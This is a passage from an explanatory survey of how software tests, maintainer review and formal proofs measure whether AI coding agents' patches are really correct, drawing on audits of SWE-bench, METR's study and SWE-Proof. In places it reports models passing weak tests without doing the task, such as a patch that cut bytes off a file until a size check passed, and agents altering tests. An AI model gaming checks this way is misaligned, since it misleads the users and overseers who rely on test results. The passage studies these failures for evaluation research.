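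The team ran the finished suites on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top agent, TRAE with the Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The second-place agent moved to first with 65.4%. Average scores fell by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, so a benchmark can evidently be difficult for models and still have weak tests.

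Strict tests can also reject correct patches. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them, GPT-5 had written tests tied to details of the reference solution. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display raw bytes, and the developers' fix happened to cut the displayed text to 42 characters. A generated test then required at most 42 characters, a limit the issue never mentioned. The team corrected such tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out all 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, so most of the rejections don't depend on those corrections.

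*SWE-ABS* calls all the rejected patches incorrect, which is probably a little too strong. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of them by cause and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They reported no "uncertain" category, whereas two-thirds of the PatchDiff sample fell into one. Some rejections are clearly right. In one Sphinx task, a patch printed the valid Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is a syntax error. Others depend on how one interprets the issue. In one Django task, the database password had to go into an environment variable, which must be text, and 25 patches omitted the conversion that a numeric password would need. The original tests used only a text password. A careful developer would probably add the conversion, but the study's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

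Tests based only on the reference solution can penalise a patch for not copying incidental choices, while those based only on the request can have wrong expected results because a model had to guess them. TestJack, Yao and colleagues' tool, tries to avoid both problems by using the request and the reference solution for different jobs. One language-model agent reads the request, looks for something the patch may have missed and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second agent then decides whether the request calls for the tested behaviour, without using the reference solution to interpret the request. If a requirement is too vague, TestJack reports a defect in the request and doesn't count the failure against the patch.

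Yao and colleagues ran TestJack on 4,487 passing attempts by recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five benchmarks. It refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one task, the official test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. A model's patch passed by cutting bytes off the end of the file until it was small enough, which made the compressed data invalid. Anyone can rerun the test behind each refutation, but a language model decided that the request implied the tested behaviour.

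### Where stronger tests found little

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a much lower rate. The researchers took working programs, had language models insert small bugs, and asked nine models to fix them. From the patches for contest-style problems, they selected 216 that had passed the available tests but differed from the original program. They submitted these to LeetCode, a programming-exercise site that runs its own full set of hidden tests. LeetCode accepted 212 and rejected 4, a false positive rate of 1.85%. With so few rejections, the true rate for such patches could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 4.7%. Experts also read 100 randomly chosen passing patches and found none wrong.

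The researchers suggest that debugging is easier to check because the model starts from a program that is already almost right. If it changes only a few lines, it has few chances to introduce a new mistake. The four rejected patches fit this explanation, though four are too few to show much. On average, 25% of their edits were necessary, compared with 45% for the accepted patches. For models writing programs from scratch, the paper cites a false positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 from the same source of problems.

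The way the benchmark was built probably helps too. The researchers kept an inserted bug only if the existing tests failed on it, so the tests were certain to cover the fault, whereas SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests may cover only one form of a problem that has several. A contest problem also states its inputs and required outputs precisely, and its solution is a short, standalone program. A Django patch, by contrast, can fix the reported page and break another that the issue's author never thought about. LeetCode's verdict is itself a test result, so a few of the 212 accepted patches could still be wrong.

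### Why the rates can't be pooled

| Audit | Passing patches examined | What counted against a patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, developers' tests | 877 from three systems | Failing an existing test | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | The same 877 | Differing from the reference solution | 260 (29.6%) |
| Wang and colleagues, by hand | 77 of those 260 | A human judgement that it was wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
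| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | Failing an added test | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | Failing an added test | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| TestJack | 4,487 attempts on five benchmarks | Failing a test based on the request | 1,545 (34.4%) |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 fixes to short programs | Rejection by LeetCode | 4 (1.85%) |

The percentages in the last column can't be meaningfully averaged because they aren't all shares of the same group. The 28.6% covers only patches that had already shown a difference, so multiplying it by the 29.6% gives about 8.5% of the original 877. The rows also overlap, since five of them draw on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks.

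Patches for the same task tend to share mistakes, which also affects the counts. The 11,041 patches average about 22 per task, so one new test can add many rejections at once, as the numeric password test did with 25. A study that examined one patch per task could find the same weak tests and report a very different rate. The same tests can also give different results on different patches. UTBoost found insufficient tests in 26 tasks, but when SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's added tests on the newer agents' patches, only 10 tasks had any rejections. For reasons like these, Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies without calculating an overall rate of incorrect patches.

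Comparisons within one sample are more reliable. On the same 11,041 patches, the SWE-ABS tests rejected about 21 times as many as UTBoost's. The number of wrong patches an audit finds therefore depends as much on its tests as on the agents, and a low count from a weak audit is weak evidence that the patches are correct.

### Reporting what remains unknown

After any of these audits, many patches that passed every test still have had no human review. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, argues that researchers should treat the correctness of such a patch as unknown unless the patch matches the developers' fix. Researchers now usually count these patches as wrong, leave them out, or trust the tests and count them as correct. This choice can change which of two repair techniques appears better.

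Nafis's alternative is to work out the difference between the two techniques' success rates for every possible combination of right and wrong among the unknown patches. If the same technique leads every time, the comparison is "decided". Otherwise it is "open". Suppose techniques A and B each submit one patch for each of four bugs:

| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
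| 2 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A |
| 3 | Unknown | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Unknown |

Let *a* be 1 if A's unknown patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define *b* in the same way for B. Bug 2 can't separate the techniques, so A's lead is

(1 + *a* − *b*) / 4

A and B each have one patch whose correctness is unknown. A's lead over B is 0 if only B's patch is correct and 50 percentage points if only A's is, so it is not yet clear whether A is ahead. If a new test shows that B's patch is wrong, A is ahead by at least 25 points. If the test instead shows that A's patch is wrong, the two could still be tied.

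Without bug 1, A's lead would be (*a* − *b*) / 3. Testing could never establish who leads, because a test can show that an unknown patch is wrong but not that it is correct, and if both are wrong the result is a tie. Someone would have to show that a patch is correct, by reviewing it or proving it equivalent to the developers' fix.

Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for Defects4J bugs, comparing one way of choosing among patches with 16 others. Only 3.9% of the patches hadn't been classified as correct or wrong, but this left four of the 16 comparisons undecided, including those with the closest competitors. Counting the unclassified patches as wrong would have produced three wins, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, and a tie. The original data didn't establish the three wins, though later evidence confirmed them.

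Nearly 35 hours of extra test runs did not settle the tied comparison, as the method predicts. It was settled in less than an hour by re-running patches that the archive had recorded as failing, even though they were essentially copies of the developers' own fix. Some of those failures turned out to be false, so recorded failures can be wrong too. On bugs where GPT-4 and another model, RepairLLaMA, had both reproduced the developers' fix exactly, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's.

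Nafis's approach often gives no answer. In one of the other datasets, it settled none of the 51 comparisons. The calculation has to allow for extreme cases, such as one technique's patches of unknown correctness all being right while the other's are all wrong. An estimate of how often such patches are wrong would narrow the range, but that estimate would have to come from an audit of similar patches.

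By convention, a SWE-bench score counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests. On Nafis's reading, the 62.2% that the top agent kept under SWE-ABS is the share of tasks on which no test has yet refuted its patch. If every rejection was right, the agent's true success rate on those 500 tasks is at most 62.2%, and further testing could only lower that limit.

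## Requirements the tests omit, and tests that demand too much

In a SWE-bench task, a user wrote the issue to report a problem, and a developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix. Neither intended to create a fair test of other people's solutions. A wrong patch can therefore pass if the tests omit something the user wanted, and a correct patch can fail if they require something nobody asked for.

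### What tests leave out

Some behaviour goes untested because nobody specified what it should be. Under the shop's discount rule, a customer who spends 110 and then returns an item worth 30 no longer qualifies for 10% off. The request doesn't cover refunds, so a tester has no expected amount to check the refund against.

A patch can also fix the reported problem but damage other code. *PatchBench* (2026) discusses this risk in SEC-bench, a set of 300 security repairs to C and C++ programs. Each task comes with one input that triggers the vulnerability, and the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks. But a patch may pass by merely suppressing that crash, or may break harmless functions. For example, an image viewer that refused to open any image would no longer crash on a malicious one.

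Coding agents seldom test speed, even though it is easy to measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems. Agents changed tests in more than a third of the fixes, but only one fix in nine included a test of performance. About a third of the performance tests and benchmarks used a toy workload. In most fixes, the merged tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix made the code faster.

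Running a program reveals little about its maintainability, or how easily people can read and change the code later. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed agents' patches for wrong behaviour and for faults of code quality such as missing tests, missing documentation and formatting problems. Projects don't always enforce such standards. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had merged 73.5% of agents' proposals to reorganise code. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that flags likely errors and poor style, often while removing old ones.

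### Code that works but can be attacked

Security is easier to test than maintainability because an attack either succeeds or fails. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) gave models 392 tasks to write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles requests from strangers. Security experts wrote attacks for each kind of application. OpenAI's o1 had the best functional score, at 60%. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from each model. The attacks can miss faults, so the true share of insecure programs could be higher.

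Newer agents write working code far more often, but much of it is still insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked agents to rebuild it from a functional description that never mentions security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a source tree. Hidden functional tests check the described behaviour, and hidden security tests replay an attack on the running program. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both functional and secure, at only 25.1%. For GPT-5.6 Sol the two rates were 89.1% and 24.7%, so about 28% of its working programs also withstood the attacks.

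These figures don't estimate how often agents' everyday code is vulnerable, because the researchers chose places where developers had already made a security mistake and favoured the harder cases among the public vulnerabilities.

One task was to import archives of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. The specification required the program to parse each file into named fields but left the method to the agent. Kimi K3 used a standard loader, wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because that loader also lets a file's author use tags to create objects of their choosing in the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed every test. Both loaders give the same result on ordinary files, so tests using only such files could not have revealed the problem.

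Asking for secure code can help. When the researchers added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that were both functional and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with little change in its functional score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. The reminder did little for weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal. Without the reminder, the six agents together succeeded on 34.3% of attempts involving memory safety and 0.7% of those involving information exposure. A careful programmer checks array bounds without being told to, but can't tell from the code whether a customer's phone number is confidential.

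Existing code also affects how secure an agent's code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) kept the task and its description fixed and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in a C or C++ project. All five agents wrote much less secure code when the similar code was insecure.

### What project maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches covering 95 issues. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest, which are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For each patch, a maintainer accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

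The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. METR included 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR used that rate as the standard and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

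The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

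METR counted any patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this error rate made little difference to the results, though the sample was small and not random.

### Functional faults and matters of style

A maintainer could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality. The first two are functional faults that a better test could in principle have caught. Poor quality covered wordy code and departures from the project's conventions, which create work for maintainers, but the program may still give the right answers.

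The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

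If every patch that the maintainers estimated was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable counts as a success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from patches that the maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready. The rest came from patches that needed more work, whether in function or in quality.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so the 24.2-point gap may not apply to later models. The study also doesn't establish whether the gap is growing. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when the analysis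 included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The maintainers also reviewed the patches under unusual conditions. They were looking at old issues and couldn't run the project's automatic checks. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, looked mainly for the opposite error, tests that demand too much. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked behaviour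 that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had various problems.

One task concerned Pylint's diagram tool, which ignored the type hints in Python code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that function, so a patch that reads type hints correctly but organises its code differently fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In a SymPy task, the tests cover three issues that the developers had fixed in one pull request, but the task description covers only one of them.

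The 59.4% applies only to the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a model might fail because a test rejects correct patches. Wu and colleagues make the same point in their review of patch correctness. If the audit is right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) have serious faults, and the number among the other 362 is unknown. Wu and colleagues also cite an inspection of every task in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, which found that 10% of the issue descriptions lacked necessary information, such as an exact name or string.

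A model can still pass many of these tasks. It must pass at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones to reach the 97% that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5. It may guess some of the developers' choices from the surrounding code, but it may also remember them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly require, and the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was introduced in Django 4.1. Over-strict tests therefore favour a model that has seen the original fix over one that works only from the description.

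OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and marked 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this human review marked 249 as broken (34.1%). The audit sorted the faults into four types:

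| Fault | What can happen | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct patch fails because it uses a different implementation | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | A model can't reasonably infer something the tests require | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | A model follows the prompt and fails | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete patch passes | Raises them |

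The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The true share may be higher than either figure, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and an incomplete patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

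Even if errors in opposite directions left the average score unchanged, the benchmark would still give a model credit for incomplete patches and mark it down for correct ones.

OpenAI traces many of the strict tests to pull requests, where a developer writes a test to check one specific change. Other correct changes may look quite different. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 differed in their code from the developers' patches, and some of those 45 edited a different part of the program. Adding tests can make the problem worse, and SWE-ABS had to correct tests it had added in 53 tasks.

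### How far reviewers agree

Human reviewers can recognise a correct patch that looks unfamiliar, but they disagree with each other. Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, recruited 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight automatic repair tools. Five developers compared each patch with the original human fix and judged whether the two were equivalent, or answered "I don't know". All five gave the same verdict on 118 patches (62.4%). When "I don't know" answers are excluded, the remaining developers agreed on 155. At least three of the five agreed on 187, so a majority vote nearly always produced an answer, though the majority could still be wrong.

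The developers' agreement was substantial by the usual conventions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.691, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also took longer over the patches on which they disagreed, which suggests that the disagreements came from harder cases and not just carelessness.

Researchers who build repair tools had already labelled the same patches, and their labels matched the majority vote 88.8% of the time. When they differed, the researchers were usually more lenient, calling ten patches correct that the majority judged wrong and two wrong that the majority judged correct. One disputed patch was for a stopwatch. The human fix updated the stop time only if the watch was running, while the tool's patch updated it only if no stop time was recorded. Those conditions often agree, but a reviewer has to work out whether they always do.

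Two test generators together exposed 51 of the 152 patches that the majority of reviewers had judged wrong, so generated tests could not replace the reviewers. The tests were still useful, because one of the 51 was a patch that the researchers had labelled correct.

METR's maintainers decided whether code was good enough to merge, which is harder to judge than whether it is equivalent to a known fix. They rejected about a third of the human patches. Changed standards may explain some of these rejections, but the result also shows how much such a decision can depend on who reviews the code and when.

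In everyday development, a merge decision depends on more than the code. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 8,106 pull requests in which agents proposed fixes. The most common reasons a pull request went unmerged were that tests failed or that another pull request had already solved the issue. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests by cause. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17% and unwanted features for 4%. In some cases the agent hadn't met a legal requirement, such as signing the project's contributor agreement. All of these would count as failures in a merge rate taken from GitHub. METR avoided most of these problems by having maintainers review the patches in private copies of the projects.

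### What makes a requirement testable

A requirement is testable if it can be stated precisely enough for a program's behaviour to show whether the program meets it. The test also has to access that behaviour in a way that every acceptable solution supports. In the Pylint task, the tests could have checked the finished diagram, or the description could have given the name `get_annotation`. SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements and interface details to its descriptions for this reason. Wu and colleagues point out that this changes the task, because the model then works from a prepared specification instead of the original issue.

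For a performance test, someone has to choose a realistic workload, a machine and a time limit, and run the test more than once because timings vary. A security policy may be simple to test. For example, to check that customers can see only their own invoices, a tester can log in as one customer and request another's invoice. The harder part is deciding who may see what and writing it down before the model starts work.

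For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, five security experts found that many existing tests searched the source code for certain text, so a program could sometimes pass a security test by including the right comment. With help from an AI agent, the experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. Each security test had to pass on the repaired version and fail on the vulnerable one, even when the repair was pasted into the vulnerable version as comments. Of 326 candidate vulnerabilities, 247 passed every stage of preparation and checking. These checks don't show that a test will accept every valid solution, because each test was run on only one.

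Maintainability takes the most effort to check because part of it remains a matter of judgement. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that tests whether patches are good enough to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The checks include tests and rubrics (written lists of criteria). In the grading scheme in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each criterion has a weight, and a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Cognition, which sells coding agents, says the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

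At 40 hours per task, 100 tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Le and colleagues needed at most 35 hours of developers' time to get five opinions on each of 189 patches, or about 11 minutes per patch. However, every new patch would need its own review.

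## What a machine-checked proof adds

A formal proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out, and a computer can check it without a human reviewer. But the proof covers only the properties that someone has written in a formal language.

A formal specification of a function usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true of the result. For the shop's discount function, the precondition could be that the order total isn't negative. The postcondition would be that the price is 90% of the total if the total is at least 100, and the full total otherwise.

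To verify the function, a tool follows each path through the code and works out what must be true for the postcondition to hold at the end. In the faulty version, totals above 100 take one path and correctly get the discount. On the other path, the function returns all remaining totals unchanged, which is correct only if none of them qualifies for the discount. A total of exactly 100 does qualify, so the proof fails. Many tools pass such conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver can report 100 as a counterexample even if nobody thought to test that amount.

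In other systems, someone has to write the proof. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, has a small program called the kernel that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The proof can come from a person or an unreliable language model, because the kernel rejects any invalid step. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof of a formal statement. There is no such guarantee when a model grades proofs in ordinary English. A failed attempt to prove a program correct is weaker evidence, since the program may be correct and the proof hard to find.

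### A sorting function that returns nothing

A specification for a sorting function might begin with the postcondition that the output is in order, so that no item is smaller than the one before it. This function satisfies it:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no items out of order, so the proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the function sorts its input. The specification also has to require that the output contain each element as many times as the input does. If it requires only the same values, the function may drop duplicates. The table shows three possible outputs for the input `[3, 1, 3]`.

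| Postcondition | `[]` | `[1, 3]` | `[1, 3, 3]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| In order, with the same values | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| In order, with each value the same number of times | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The last version is the usual definition of sorting, but it can still omit something the user wants. A clerk who sorts invoices by date may expect invoices with the same date to stay in their original order.

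A bad precondition can also make a proof worthless. If the precondition limits the input to lists of one item, a function that returns its input unchanged will verify. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it and every function verifies, a result logicians call vacuous.

### Specifications for 500 real issues

Most research on verified code has used short, standalone tasks, often with the specification supplied. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) instead wrote formal specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, where each fix has to work inside a large project.

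A language-model agent writes each specification after seeing the issue, the developers' fix, the old code and the hidden tests. It also translates the fixed and the faulty code into a language the verifier accepts. The team did this separately for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, which checks a small programming language embedded in Lean; and Lean itself. Nagini and Velvet rely on an SMT solver. With Lean, an agent writes the proof and Lean's kernel checks it.

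In one Matplotlib issue, part of a histogram fell outside the plot because the program calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification for the limits requires a rectangle that contains every point and has a point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, any rectangle containing every point would pass, however large.

The fix calls an existing function that selects points. Verifying that function and everything it calls would be impractical, so the specification assumes, as an axiom, that the function returns exactly the original points in order when set to keep them all. Nagini needed 264 axioms across the 500 issues, Velvet 80 and Lean 3. In Lean, an agent can often prove the result for every possible behaviour of an unchanged function, so it doesn't have to assume a particular one.

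Each specification must then pass a series of checks, which the researchers call gates. The verifier must accept the fixed code, reject the faulty code, and reject at least 80% of the mutants of the fixed code. In practice it rejected about 99% of the mutants. Other programs run the real, unchanged functions to look for violations of the axioms, and compare the translated fix with the project's own code on generated inputs.

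Language-model auditors attack the specification as well. They try to write a wrong program that verifies, find a correct program that fails to verify, or work out the fix from the specification alone. An auditor's opinion that a specification is weak doesn't count unless the verifier accepts the wrong program. When an attack succeeds, the specification goes back for revision.

### What the specifications did for Claude Opus 4.8

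Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 issues to Claude Opus 4.8 under several conditions. Ranges in the table cover the three verifiers.

| What the model received | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The issue | Hidden tests | 85.0% |
| The issue (same patches) | Hidden tests and an adversarial audit | 58.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a request to write its own specification | Hidden tests | 83.8–85.6% |
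| The issue and the location of the fix | Hidden tests | 88.2% |
| A formal specification and a verifier | Hidden tests | 94.0–96.2% |
| A formal specification and a verifier | Hidden tests, a proof and a matching patch | 93.6–95.0% |
| Structured requirements in English | Hidden tests | 97.8% |
| Structured requirements in English | Hidden tests and an adversarial audit | 80.0% |

The audit overturned about 134 of the roughly 425 patches that had passed the tests, or 31.5%. This lowered the success rate across all 500 issues by 26.8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues incorrectly describe the 26.8% as a share of the patches that passed the tests.

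This figure comes from testing, not from a proof. A language model, guided by the formal specification, looked for behaviour on which a patch was wrong. A finding counted only if a test failed on the model's patch and passed on the developers' fix. As with PatchDiff, a difference from the developers' fix isn't always an error. The SWE-Proof audit discards tests of behaviour the task doesn't require, but a model decides which tests those are. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the audit of these patches was run. One appendix passage describes it as not yet run, but the main results and a table of completed runs include it.

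The same audit cut the success rate much further on 242 SWE-bench Pro tasks, from 61.2% to 17.4%, overturning about 72% of the patches that had passed. Ma and colleagues think the hidden tests cover a smaller share of the changed behaviour in these larger tasks. Larger tasks may also leave more choices open, in which case the audit would find more harmless differences.

A correct specification substantially raised the average test score on SWE-bench Verified, to about 95%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change. With that information alone, the score was 88.2% in the main results but averaged 92.3% over four repeated runs. Compared with that average, Nagini's specifications added about 4 points.

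On SWE-bench Pro, the supplied formal specifications didn't help. The model resolved 55.8% to 59.9% of the tasks with them and 61.2% without them. The fixes change nine functions on average, but the specifications describe only one or two. The researchers suggest that this led the model to focus on too small a part of each task.

Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the two kinds of specification were checked differently. An auditor searched the finished Python patch for errors when the requirements were in English. For formal specifications, the verifier checked a separate implementation, and three model judges decided whether the patch did the same thing. Patches written from formal specifications might also have lost points if an auditor had searched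 them for errors. Patches written from English requirements did slightly better on the hidden tests alone.

### Specifications that cover too little

When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification, its test score stayed close to the original 85.0%. To find out why, the researchers asked it for specifications without patches and had three model auditors judge each one. On average, 56% of the specifications passed, ranging from 46.0% with Nagini to 61.4% with Lean.

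In each of four runs with Nagini, the model's implementation verified against the specification the model had written on at least 499 of the 500 issues. Few specifications had a false axiom, excluded inputs they should have covered, or allowed a buggy version of the functions they described. About 13% wrongly ruled out the intended behaviour. The most common fault, in 42.5% of specifications, was leaving out part of what the issue required.

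A specification is *faithful* if it covers all the behaviour the request calls for. If a customer asked the shop to correct both prices and refunds, a perfect specification of the price function alone would be unfaithful, because the model could prove that function correct and leave the refunds wrong.

Whether the model wrote an acceptable specification also varied from run to run. With Nagini, it succeeded in all four runs on 24% of the issues, in some but not all on 49%, and in none on 28%.

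Specifications were unfaithful more often when the patch failed. The auditors, who saw neither the patches nor the test results, rejected 92% of the specifications from attempts that failed the hidden tests and 51% of those from attempts that passed. The second figure shows that a model can often write a patch that passes without writing down everything the patch should do. Bad specifications didn't necessarily cause the failures, since a difficult issue could make both the specification and the patch go wrong.

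Other work on verified code has found a similar contrast between writing proofs and writing specifications. Benchmarks such as VERINA, CLEVER and vericoding test models on standalone programs, and VERINA scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Alessandro Sosso and colleagues that found proof-writing agents have nearly reached the maximum score on existing Lean benchmarks. But in *CodeSpecBench* (2026), which they also cite, the best model passed only 20.2% of the tasks that required specifications for whole code repositories.

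### What still has to be trusted

SWE-Proof aims to guarantee that a Python patch will resolve the issue if the patch matches a verified implementation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee isn't itself a proof. It depends on the axioms, which are supported by testing. Across both benchmarks, programs made 25.7 million observations of the real functions and found no violation of any specification the team released. That is strong evidence for the kinds of input the programs generated, but it doesn't rule out violations on untested inputs.

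The guarantee also depends on whether the Python patch that the project runs matches the verified code, because the verifier checks a model of the fix written in its own language. The researchers compared the two on about 188 million inputs and found no disagreement. For Velvet and Lean, however, an agent first had to translate the verified code back into Python, a step they call the weakest link in the guarantee. When Claude Opus 4.8 submitted its own work, model judges decided whether the patch and the verified code matched. They accepted 99.5% of 4,987 submissions, but nobody has proved that the accepted patches match the verified code.

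The auditors are language models too. They found almost no faults in the released specifications, but that was bound to happen because the team had sent faulty ones back for revision. If the models that wrote the specifications and the models that attacked them miss the same kind of fault, repeated attacks won't reveal it. The researchers checked some of the results by hand but say that checking them all wasn't practical.

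No gate can prove that a specification matches what the user wanted. In one scikit-learn issue, the user complained about a threshold above one and proposed capping thresholds at one. The developers made the first threshold infinite instead, and the hidden test requires infinity, so the specification does too. The specification matches the test, but someone who had read only the issue could reasonably call it wrong.

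Two specifications of the same fix can also require different things. The fix for one Django issue was to clear an object's in-memory identifier when the object is deleted. The Velvet specification requires the program to clear the identifier and return the number of deleted rows it was given. The Nagini specification also requires it to issue exactly one deletion command and to leave the object unchanged if the database rejects the deletion. Both specifications passed every gate, but a program that satisfies the Velvet one could violate the Nagini one, so readers need the specification to know what "verified" means.

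Some changes don't fit this kind of specification. For 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the team couldn't build a specification with any of the verifiers. Most of those tasks only renamed or moved code, so the program computed the same values before and after the fix.

### Faults in formal statements

Mathematical problems are usually more precise than bug reports, but people and models still make mistakes when they translate them into formal statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five benchmarks that score models on proving theorems in Lean. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across 13 released versions, which contain about 10,000 problems in total.

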